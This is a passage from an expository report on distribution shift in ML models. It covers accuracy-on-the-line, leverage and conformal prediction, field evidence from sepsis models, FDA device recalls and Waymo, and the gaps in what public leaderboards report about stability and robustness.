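These tests take work, and they might be unnecessary if the model with the best ordinary accuracy were also the best on new populations. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found strong evidence for this in images. They trained more than 3,000 models and measured each one's accuracy on held-out cases from the training population and on cases from a different one. The two were related by a nearly straight line:

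Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in randomized smoothing, and the constants a and b depend on the two populations. For example, if a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 90% ordinary accuracy gets 78% in the new population and one with 95% gets 87%, so their ranking stays the same.

The line explained at least 94% of the variation in nine of the ten main comparisons, which included satellite images from later years. Old and new types of model, trained on different amounts of data, fell on the same line. This is surprising because the mathematical bounds on error in a new population allow far more scatter.

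In *Toward Robust, Reliable, and Generalizable Models for Tabular Data*, Gardner (2024) extended the evidence to tables by testing 19 types of model on 15 tasks. He found a correlation of 0.81 between ordinary accuracy and accuracy after a shift. Part of that correlation could arise because some tasks are easy in both populations, which would not help in choosing between models. But when Gardner averaged each model's results over tasks, the correlation was 0.96 on ten of the tasks and 0.83 on the other five, so models with higher ordinary accuracy also tended to be more accurate after a shift.

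Tuned tree ensembles lost 1.3 percentage points of accuracy when predicting incomes in a new region, but 22.6 points when predicting repayment of home-equity loans for borrowers in a different risk band. Ordinary accuracy and the change in the share of positive outcomes together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on the new data. A lender doesn't know the new default rate until the loans have run, so it can't use that formula beforehand unless it can justify an assumption such as label shift.

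Training methods designed for distribution shift narrowed the gap between accuracy inside and outside the training population, but mainly by lowering accuracy inside it. None consistently beat standard tree ensembles. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) found that models using all the available inputs were more accurate, both inside and outside the training population, than models using only inputs that cause the outcome. The reason for using only causes is that they should affect the outcome in the same way everywhere.

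### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues reported exceptions to their own finding. Models that were 95% accurate on tissue slides from the hospitals used in training scored between 50%, no better than chance, and 95% on slides from a hospital not included in the training data. The main cause was probably differences in how hospitals stain and photograph their slides. A hospital that chose a model by the first measure of accuracy could have ended up with one at either extreme.

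Later work found more exceptions. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) cites a large study that found a straight-line relationship between performance inside (ID) and outside (OOD) the training distribution on only some data sets. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant inputs, both of which loan records may well have, can be enough to reverse the relationship.

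For tabular data, the kind of shift seems to matter most. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 86,000 model configurations on five data sets. Accuracy on the original population was a good guide to accuracy on the new one when mainly the mix of people changed, but not when the same characteristics led to different outcomes. The second kind of change dominated in 80% of the 169 pairs of populations they examined.

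Models that are more accurate on data like their training data can be less accurate on part of a new population, even when the two accuracies correlate strongly overall. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such cases among 71,433 chest X-rays from a hospital system that wasn't in the training data. They tested 1,800 models and found a correlation of 0.86 across all the X-rays, but −0.60 in a subset of 55,000.

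A small invented example shows how both can be true:

| | Ordinary accuracy | Right on 770 patients | Right on the other 230 | Right on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 80% | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| Model F | 90% | 580 | 200 | 780 |

Model F is better overall, but worse for most patients.

To test whether such a subset would turn up in any long enough search, the researchers chose the cases with one set of models and checked the correlation on others. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and choosing the cases that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero. The search also found no large subsets in some data sets. In one collection of drawings, the subset contained only 6% of the images. The reversal in the X-rays is therefore probably real, and it affected recognisable groups, including patients with conditions of the lining around the lungs.

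A company can sometimes check whether the line holds without collecting new outcomes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes a method of counting how often pairs of models give the same answer in each population. When accuracy follows a straight line, this agreement usually follows the same one. Otherwise, agreement doesn't follow a line either. The lender could train 20 models, compare their decisions on unlabelled applications from abroad, and estimate accuracy from the line. But *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods of predicting accuracy from unlabelled cases fail when groups differ in a misleading clue that the models rely on, which is when a warning would be most useful.

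### The applicability domain in chemistry

If a system may not be accurate in every new case, it needs some way to recognise the cases it should pass to a person. Chemical regulators have long required something similar. Companies can sometimes use a model to predict a chemical's toxicity from its structure, which may avoid an animal test. Under principles the OECD agreed in 2004, a model for regulatory use should have "a defined domain of applicability".

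The OECD doesn't prescribe one method, but a common choice is leverage, which measures how unusual a case's inputs are compared with the training data:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Here x is the list of the new case's inputs, with a 1 added at the start, and X is the table of all training inputs in the same form. The usual cut-off is

h* = 3(p + 1) / n

where p is the number of inputs and n the number of training cases. The average leverage of the training cases is (p + 1)/n, so a case counts as outside the domain if its leverage is more than three times the average.

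For the earlier rule y = 2x, with 11 training examples at x = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, the cut-off is 3 × 2 / 11 = 0.55. For x = 10, the leverage is 0.32, and for x = 15 it is 1.00, so the developer should reject the prediction at 15. The domain ends at about 12.1, slightly beyond the last example.

Leverage can also detect unusual combinations of values that checking one column at a time would miss. Suppose a lender has 100 past loans, and income and debt have a correlation of 0.9. An applicant whose income and debt are both 1.5 standard deviations above average has a leverage of 0.03, well below the cut-off of 0.09. If the applicant's debt is instead 1.5 standard deviations below average, the leverage is 0.46. Neither the income nor the debt is unusual on its own, but hardly anyone in the data has that much income and so little debt.

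Leverage does not detect gaps within the range of the training data. If the training examples lie between 0 and 3 and between 7 and 10, and their average is 5, the point x = 5 has the lowest possible leverage even though no example is closer than two units to it. Leverage also depends only on the inputs, so a chemical whose measured properties all look ordinary can have low leverage and still be toxic through a mechanism that no chemical in the training data had.

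### Out-of-distribution detectors

Leverage suits formulas with few inputs. For images, text and large tables, developers more often use an out-of-distribution detector, a program that scores how unfamiliar each case is and flags those that score above a threshold. Some detectors measure the distance to the nearest training cases, often using the model's internal representations. The simplest detectors flag cases where the model's confidence, meaning its highest predicted probability, is low.

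A model can be confidently wrong on inputs unlike its training data, so its confidence is a weak signal of whether it is right. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that ReLU networks, whose class scores continue in straight lines beyond the training data, generally become almost certain of some class as an input moves far enough away. For example, if a lending model's score for "repays" keeps rising with income, an income mistyped as $90 million may lead it to approve the application with near certainty.

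Cheng, Jia and colleagues removed one category from the tabular data used to train models, then checked whether the models were less confident about cases from that category. They measured the result with AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. TabPFN v2 had the best average rank of the seven models, but its AUC was 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.67 on the four data sets, scarcely better than guessing on three of them. The researchers nevertheless conclude that it can detect new categories well.

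*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that many detectors also fail when a case contains a strong, misleading shortcut, because the model remains highly confident in its wrong answer. The doctors' ink marks around skin lesions could have this effect.

Even an accurate detector can also create a lot of work. Suppose 1% of 10,000 applicants are outside the domain, and a detector flags 95% of them and 5% of everyone else. It flags 95 applicants outside the domain and 495 inside it, so 84% of the warnings are false alarms. That may be acceptable if a loan officer can review 590 files, but staff who find nothing wrong in most of them may stop looking closely.

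In *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (2026), Hu and Ghelichi, who work in risk management at TD Bank, looked for signs of unreliable predictions in how TabPFN v2 arranges cases internally. They built artificial tasks in which they knew every true probability. On harder tasks, the arrangement broke into more short-lived clusters. In 45 runs on one type of task, the number of these clusters had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the average error in the model's stated confidence. The signal applies to a whole table, not to a single applicant, and Hu and Ghelichi have not yet shown that it works on real loans.

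A detector that checks only inputs cannot identify a change in the behavior of applicants who resemble those in the training data. If a recession doubles the default rate among applicants whose files have not changed, every application will still look normal.

### Conformal prediction

Instead of flagging unfamiliar cases, a lender could attach a range to each prediction. Conformal prediction does this for any model and comes with a guarantee. To build 90% ranges for its loss estimates, the lender would:

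1. Set aside 999 loans that it didn't use in training.
2. Calculate the model's error on each one, ignoring the sign.
3. Sort the errors and take the 900th smallest, say $3,000.
4. Report each new estimate as a range of plus or minus $3,000.

If the new loan comes from the same population, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The error is therefore among the 900 smallest, and the range contains the true loss, at least 90% of the time. The proof needs no assumption about how the model works.

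The guarantee requires the old and new loans to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If larger errors become more common, the new loan's error is more likely to rank near the top, and the guarantee no longer applies. For example, the tree ensemble can't predict a loss above $20,000. For a borrower who will cost the lender $45,000, the model's range ends at $23,000 or lower, so it misses the actual loss for every such borrower.

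The guarantee is also only an average over all cases, even when the data have not shifted. Ranges that always miss for the 2% of borrowers with extreme losses can still reach 90% coverage overall by covering 91.8% of everyone else. A regulator who sees "90% coverage" should therefore also request the figure for unusual cases.

Ryan Tibshirani, Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues showed in 2019 how to restore the guarantee under covariate shift. The lender gives more weight to past loans that resemble the new applicants, and to set those weights it has to know how much more common each kind of applicant has become. When too few past loans resemble an applicant, the method returns an infinitely wide range, which is useless as an estimate but gives the lender a clear reason to send the file to a loan officer.

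For other shifts, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adjusting the ranges as outcomes arrive. Each miss makes later ranges wider, and each success makes them slightly narrower, so coverage approaches 90% over time whatever happens to the population. This works well for forecasts whose outcomes are known the next day. But a lender may wait three years to learn that a range was too narrow, and by then it will have used the same width for thousands of other borrowers.

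## Records of models over time and across sites

A test on held-out dates or branches covers only the changes in the tester's data. Records of models in use show which changes occurred in practice and how often each occurred. In medicine, these include changes in patients, treatments and how hospitals measure and record data, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023).

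Causes are harder to identify from field records than from a laboratory test, in which the tester changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. A hospital may get new scanners, new billing rules and older patients in the same year, so a fall in the model's accuracy is hard to attribute to any one of them. Field records also lack reliable outcomes for people affected by the model's decisions.

### Outcomes that a model has changed

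A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A hospital sees what happens to its patients, but treatment may have changed the outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and drugs, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the warning looks like a false alarm.

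Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. If treatment prevents 40 of those 50 from deteriorating, only 10 of the 100 warnings look correct afterwards.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how acting on a published hospital model's warnings affects its measured performance. The more often doctors acted on the warnings, and the better the treatment worked, the lower the model's AUC fell, although its predictions had not changed. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating the effect of the treatment and using it to calculate what the model would have scored without that effect. This recovered the true figures in their simulations, but it requires data on everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and nobody can test whether something is missing. A hospital could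 instead hide the warnings for randomly chosen patients, but this is hard to defend once doctors rely on them.

The error can also make a model look better than it is. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withhold a treatment that would have saved the patient, and the death then counts as a correct prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows that a model can harm patients in this way and still separate high-risk from low-risk patients well. The AUC measures only that separation, so a hospital can't tell from the AUC alone whether a model in use is helping.

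### Nineteen years of kidney patients

In *Beyond Single-Objective Accuracy*, Campos, Rocha and colleagues used a Brazilian registry of 67,267 kidney patients and 9.6 million clinical events from 1997 to 2015 to predict which patients would die in a given calendar year. In the main comparison, they tested models on each year from 2007 to 2015. They trained the models on the ten years before each test year, except for foundation models, which they gave examples from those years instead. Because the models were updated for each test year, these results don't show how a model's performance would decline without updates.

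They measured three properties:

- **Discrimination** is how well a model separates patients who die from those who survive. The F1 score combines the share of deaths that the model predicted with the share of its predicted deaths that occurred, and a perfect model scores 1.
- **Calibration** is how well predicted probabilities match what happens. A calibration error of 0.20 means that the two differ by 20 percentage points on average.
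- **Risk ranking** is whether patients who die sooner get higher predicted risks. The C-index is the chance that the model puts two patients in the right order, here over two years, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | F1, average | F1 in 2015 | Calibration error, average | C-index, 2007–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (tree ensemble) | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.089 | 0.377 |
| XGBoost (tree ensemble) | 0.238 | 0.164 | 0.180 | 0.445 |
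| TabPFN (foundation model) | 0.221 | 0.103 | 0.215 | 0.420 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.222 | 0.109 | 0.263 | 0.542 |
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN (also uses the year of each record) | 0.316 | 0.212 | 0.240 | 0.433 |

A different model did best on each measure. The random forest had the best calibration but the worst average F1, while TabICL had the best ranking but the worst calibration. Even TabICL's ranking was only slightly better than guessing.

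The three properties also changed differently over time. Discrimination peaked around 2008–2009 and then declined towards 2015, even when the researchers updated the models every year. Calibration had worsened for every type of model by 2015. Ranking didn't show the same decline. For Drift-Resilient TabPFN, the C-index was 0.54 in 2007 and 0.63 in 2013. The registry had too little follow-up to calculate the C-index after 2013, so it was missing for 2015, the year of the largest shift.

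The shift in 2015 came mainly from record-keeping. The registry's data were cut short, so the share of patients with a recorded death fell from about 10% to 4.2%. Such a fall lowers F1 even if a model still distinguishes patients who die from those who survive as well as before. For example, a model that flags half of the patients who die and 10% of those who survive has an F1 of 0.42 when 10% of patients die and 0.26 when 4.2% do.

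Campos and colleagues also looked for a cause by deleting 11 kinds of medication record from the 2015 data. All five standard models improved, with XGBoost's F1 rising from 0.149 to 0.181 and TabPFN's from 0.141 to 0.201. These models had apparently learned patterns in how hospitals recorded medicines, and the patterns no longer held. Drift-Resilient TabPFN got slightly worse when the researchers deleted these records for half of the patients, so it seems to have relied on them differently.

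The comparison between models is less certain than the overall pattern. The F1 scores for 2015 in the medication experiment differ from those in the main results, and TabICL scores below XGBoost in one set but above it in the other. The yearly C-indices for Drift-Resilient TabPFN average 0.56, not 0.433, which would put it ahead of TabICL. The shift is also not the only cause of the calibration errors, because the researchers trained the models on equal numbers of deaths and survivors. Only 4–26% of the test patients died each year, so the models would tend to overestimate risk even in a stable population.

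### One sepsis model in many hospitals

External validation means testing a model at sites that had no part in its development. A well-known case is a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined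 results from 11 sites and found an average AUC of 0.65.

Part of the gap comes from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes to define sepsis, which he considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics already suspects an infection, so some alerts gave doctors little new information.

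Performance also varied between hospitals. Patel and colleagues list a study of nine hospitals in which the AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, cancer patients and people with several illnesses.

Epic released a revised model in 2022 that each hospital can adjust using its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had made this adjustment:

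| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

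The revised model is clearly better, and its AUC roughly matches or exceeds Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But a hospital can't copy another's threshold, because Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan. The model did best where most sepsis began in the emergency department, probably because sepsis that develops later in a hospital stay is harder to predict.

The last row of the table makes the results look better than they would be in use. Following Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, 60% of the remaining cases is only about 42% of all cases.

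The alerts could also have affected the outcomes. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt both, which would make the model look more accurate. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model came into use, so this effect was probably small.

### When a vendor replaces the model

The same study was able to measure the effect of a version change because the old model kept running in the background after the new one took over. On the same patients, the old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems, and the new model's AUC was higher in all of them.

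Even so, a hospital that switched versions would also have had to change its alert threshold. Both models give scores from 0 to 100, but the studies of the old model that Patel and colleagues reviewed used thresholds of 5, 6 or 8. The new model needed thresholds of 14 to 37 to catch 60% of cases, so a hospital that kept a threshold of 6 would have had many more alerts than it intended.

Predictive churn, where two versions of a model give different predictions for the same patients, can also go unnoticed when the average improves. If each version catches 60% of sepsis cases, up to 40% of all cases could be ones that the old version catches and the new one misses, so a hospital has to compare the two versions patient by patient.

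Language models can change in less predictable ways, and the provider often decides when. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. Accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve on these questions, but the model improved at questions that required combining several facts. The June version also added formatting marks around its code, which could break a program that expected only code, even when the code was right.

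These models are old, so the figures say little about the size of changes today. They do show that an update can improve one task and damage another, so a higher overall score doesn't prove that a new version is safe for a particular use. If a bank approved its payslip-reading agent on the March version, it has no direct evidence about the June one. Before switching, it could:

1. Keep the files from the original approval and run them twice through the old version, to see how many decisions differ without any update.
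2. Run the same files through the new version and count the decisions that differ from the old ones.
3. Sort the changes into corrected mistakes and new mistakes, and have a loan officer review the new ones.
4. Reset any thresholds and check that other software can still read the answers.

If 2% of decisions differ in the first step and 7% in the second, most of the changes come from the update. The bank can make this comparison only if the provider keeps the old version available for a while, so its contract should require this. The FDA's change-control plans let a device maker agree on similar tests in advance, but a company that builds on someone else's language model may not know what the next update will change.

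### Outside tests of authorised devices

Epic's model received unusual scrutiny. For most medical AI devices, public records don't show whether anyone tested them at an outside site. Manufacturers bring nearly all of these devices to the US market by showing substantial equivalence to an existing device, which doesn't generally require a new study on patients.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used GPT-4.1 to read the public summaries for 1,227 authorised AI devices. The share that mentioned testing at two or more sites rose over the years from 20% to more than 50%. About 10% described prospective tests, which collect new cases instead of using old records. When people checked a sample, they agreed with the model on 90% of the summaries for both questions.

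A device can be tested at several hospitals and still have had no external validation if those same hospitals supplied its training data. Device summaries often lack the detail needed to check this. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), only 127 of 691 devices (18.4%) had summaries that reported where the studies took place.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found reported clinical studies for only 55.9% of 903 devices. The summaries for another 24.1% stated that there had been no such study, and the rest didn't specify.

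Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for stronger evidence in registered trials. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025 to such trials, and only three of those trials had a main outcome that directly mattered to patients, such as survival or serious illness. They found the trials mostly through links on FDA pages, so they probably missed some that began after authorisation. Makers may also have given the FDA results that never became public, so the figures cover only the evidence a hospital can check for itself.

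### A randomised trial in Sweden

Breast screening is an example of AI doing well in ordinary use. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) report a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, each randomly assigned to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software scored each examination for risk, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas.

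Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, with no more false alarms. The women were assigned at random, so the groups differed only by chance and in how their mammograms were read. This makes it possible to identify the cause of a difference in results, which is difficult with most field records. The trial also followed the women after screening, so it could count cancers that both the software and the radiologists had missed.

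Those later cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference could be due to chance. Together, these figures imply that AI-supported reading found about 29% more cancers at screening. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm, so the trial provides stronger evidence that AI support improves detection than that it improves health.

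The result is good evidence for Swedish screening, and for programmes with similar women, machines and working methods. It doesn't show how much performance varies between countries, and a larger trial in the same programme wouldn't either, though it would reduce the role of chance. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so a clinic there would be making a different change from the one in the trial. It might gain more from the software, or lack the safeguard of a second reader for the riskiest cases. Before using the software, a clinic could test it on its own past mammograms, including those of women who later developed cancer, and it should repeat this check if the vendor has released a new version since the trial.

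### Recalls of medical devices

Recalls reveal problems that testing before authorisation failed to prevent. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) had been recalled. There were 182 recall events, 43.4% of them within a year of the device's clearance.

That share is partly due to timing, because recently cleared devices have not been on the market long enough to have a late recall. But recalls were still concentrated in the early years after the researchers adjusted for this. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall within one year of clearance, another 3.1% in the next two years and 1.7% in the two after that. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the 182 recall events.

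Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. They did not adjust for whether a device included hardware, which may matter a lot. In Ren, Zheng and colleagues' *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices.

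Ren and colleagues found a recall rate of 2.6% for devices with a clinical study and 7.8% for those without. The difference shrank when they accounted for hardware and other features. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported safety problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without. The plausible ranges were roughly 1–13% and 2–17%, so the data are consistent with either a large benefit from clinical studies or no benefit.

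Recall counts are also a poor measure of robustness or extrapolation. The problems Ren and colleagues found most often among recalled devices concerned how people used them, including using software in ways the maker hadn't expected. A maker can also fix a fault through a software update that doesn't count as a recall, and a fault in a device that few hospitals use may go unnoticed.

### Collisions with gates and chains

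A single recall can show how a system fails under particular conditions. In May 2025, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, recalled 1,212 vehicles. According to NHTSA (2025), the US road safety regulator, software released before 7 November 2024 could cause the vehicles to hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions* (2025) reports that Waymo knew of 16 such collisions between 2022 and late 2024, none of which caused injuries.

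The regulator, NHTSA, had opened an investigation in May 2024. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* states that Waymo's own safety processes had already identified these barriers as an area for improvement, and that Waymo was working on updates when the investigation began. Testing had therefore at least partly caught the weakness, but the cars were carrying passengers before Waymo had fixed it. In discussions with NHTSA, Waymo reported nine more collisions, the last on 11 December 2024.

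Such failures appear in use partly because of the number of rides. At the time of the recall, Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. If a dangerous arrangement of chains caused a collision once in a million rides, a fleet of that size would have one about every four weeks, but a test of a few thousand rides would almost certainly not include one.

The 16 collisions don't give a failure rate without the number of gates and chains the cars passed safely. The recall date is also misleading, because Waymo had installed the corrected software on the whole fleet by 26 December 2024, more than four months before it filed the recall. According to NHTSA's report, the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions, which is a weaker claim than that it eliminated them.

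Each collision can still improve later tests. A developer can rebuild the scene in simulation, vary the height of the chain, the light and the car's speed, and test every new software version in it before release. The developer can then control the possible causes, which the original record did not allow, in a situation that has occurred on a real street.

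## What public leaderboards report and why these properties are rare

Most buyers have no records of how the models they are considering perform in real use, so they often start with a public leaderboard. Leaderboards mainly show average scores on fixed tests. A lender can see which model is right most often on those tests, but can seldom see how many of a model's answers would change on a second run or after a small change to the input.

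### Counts from published evaluations

The best counts of what evaluations measure come from medicine. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, a review in the journal JAMA, covers 519 studies. According to Inside Precision Medicine, a trade publication, 95.4% of them used accuracy as their main measure, 15.8% assessed fairness, bias or toxicity, and 1.2% assessed calibration and uncertainty. The review concluded that robustness had received limited attention.

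The review *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* defines robustness broadly, to include both altered questions, such as those with typing errors, and identical questions asked again. A count of that category therefore can't separate robustness from stability. Extrapolation isn't one of the review's seven categories.

*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (2026) found robustness measures in 17 of 247 studies (6.9%) and accuracy measures in 143 (57.9%). The true share for robustness could be lower, because the reviewers counted terms such as "coherence" and "redundancy" towards it, and grading an answer's coherence doesn't test what happens when the question changes. A language model sorted the terms, and the reviewers checked its sorting automatically, without human raters.

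Both reviews stop at January 2025 or earlier, so they miss most of the recent experiments with altered exam questions and patient messages.

The evidence is less direct for the companies that build the largest models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, found that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but few do so on "responsible AI" benchmarks. AI News reports that most entries in the survey's table of these benchmarks are empty, and that only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of them. An empty entry doesn't prove that a developer never tested stability or robustness, because the benchmarks cover subjects such as fairness and security, and the developer may have kept its results private.

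Anka Reuel and colleagues assessed 24 AI benchmarks in 2024 and found that most did not even report whether their results were statistically significant.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) compared agent benchmarks with a list of 12 kinds of measurement, including cost, tool use and reproducibility. No benchmark covered more than four or five. However, the list came from what those benchmarks and 14 unpublished projects had measured, so each benchmark was likely to cover only part of it.

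### Three current leaderboards

TabArena (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), which ranks models for tabular data, comes closest to testing stability after retraining. It trains each model on 30 different splits of a small data set, or nine of a larger one, and combines the results into a ranking with confidence intervals. The repeats make the ranking less dependent on luck, but the ranking doesn't show how many individual predictions changed from one split to the next.

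That figure would take little work to add. On a small data set, TabArena tests every row ten times, each time with a model trained on a different random two-thirds of the rows. It already saves the predictions, so counting the rows whose predictions differ would not require training another model.

TabArena doesn't test extrapolation or distribution shift. Erickson and colleagues included only data sets for which a random split is appropriate, and left tests on later dates, new groups and other shifts for future work.

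Chatbot Arena shows users two models' answers to the same question and ranks the models by the users' votes. The questions are varied because users write their own, but the ranking doesn't measure whether a model would give the same answer to a repeated or reworded question.

Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) covers nine benchmarks for agents. Its main page gives the accuracy and cost of the best agents on each benchmark, but no score for repeated runs, altered requests or shifted tasks. The Princeton team has stopped adding new models to HAL to concentrate on measuring reliability, for which it has a separate dashboard.

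### Twelve passes instead of one

Cost is the easiest explanation to check, because the protocol that Rabanser and colleagues used for that dashboard is public:

| Test | Passes through all the tasks |
|---|---|
| Same tasks repeated | 5 |
| Instructions reworded in five ways | 5 |
| Tools that sometimes fail | 1 |
| Changed data formats and tool names | 1 |
| Total | 12 |

A leaderboard that reports only accuracy needs just one pass through the tasks. On HAL, one pass through the GAIA tasks cost between $178 and $562 for each of the three best agents, so 12 passes would cost about $2,100 to $6,700 per agent. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. At the same prices, 12 passes would have cost about $480,000.

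A leaderboard could save money by repeating only some of the tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks, so 12 full passes take 1,980 attempts. One full pass plus 11 passes through 40 randomly chosen tasks takes 605 attempts, or 3.7 times the cost of a single pass. The results would be less precise, since the margin of error for an average score under Hoeffding's bound is 0.21 with 40 tasks and 0.11 with 165.

Retraining takes far more computing time. For each of the 30 splits of a small data set, TabArena tries up to 201 settings for a model and trains eight copies with each, which makes up to 48,240 copies for one type of model on one data set. Erickson and colleagues trained about 25 million copies, which took roughly 15 years of computing time. Most of that time went into searching for good settings, and a fair test of retraining has to repeat the search. An outside leaderboard usually can't retrain a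 large language model, even with enough computing power, because it doesn't have the developer's data.

*Beyond IID* provides direct evidence that cost limits testing. It set the number of repeats partly to save computing, and left one model out of the largest data sets because running it there would have cost too much. But cost is a weak explanation for companies that spend millions of dollars on training, since $6,700 would add little to such a budget. Cost also can't explain why TabArena doesn't report changes in predictions it has already saved.

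### Which changes to test

Even the operators of a well-funded leaderboard would have to decide which changes to test. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues propose four kinds for industrial agents: rewording the request, renaming equipment, expressing time periods differently and adding irrelevant details. They say the field still needs a shared set of such changes.

It may be difficult to agree on which wordings are equivalent. In one example, they replace "last week" with "two weeks ago to one week ago" and treat the two as equivalent. On a Wednesday, many people would take "last week" to mean the previous Monday to Sunday. The new wording covers different days, so an agent might be right to change its answer.

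A robustness score can also depend heavily on which changes to the input are tested. In one benchmark that Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues describe, an agent's success rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when the requests it received resembled the vague ones that machine operators write. A leaderboard that tested only typing errors might have shown almost no drop. Robustness scores from leaderboards that test different changes aren't comparable, even if the scores have the same name.

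The right test also depends on the intended use, and the people who run a general leaderboard don't know whether a reader needs a test on later dates or on a new region. Rabanser and colleagues advise readers of their reliability score to weight or leave out parts of it according to the use. All this makes a single robustness score harder to publish. That may be why leaderboards leave such scores out, but this is an inference.

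Neither problem affects tests of stability on a rerun. The tester changes nothing between runs, so testers only have to agree on the number of runs and how to compare the answers. Stability must therefore be missing from leaderboards for other reasons.

### One ranking, on familiar tasks

One likely cause is that a single ranking suits both readers, who can see at once which model comes first, and developers, who can advertise a first place. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, note that a model's rank is associated with its commercial adoption. Results on several properties would often produce several winners, as in the earlier comparison of two loan models. Developers plausibly prefer to publish the figure on which they lead, but none of these sources shows that a developer withheld a stability or robustness result for that reason.

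According to *Beyond IID*, standard benchmarks for tabular data also consist mostly of tasks on which foundation models already excel, and leave out the hardest ones. Some of the researchers who wrote the paper built TabArena, so they are partly criticizing their own work.

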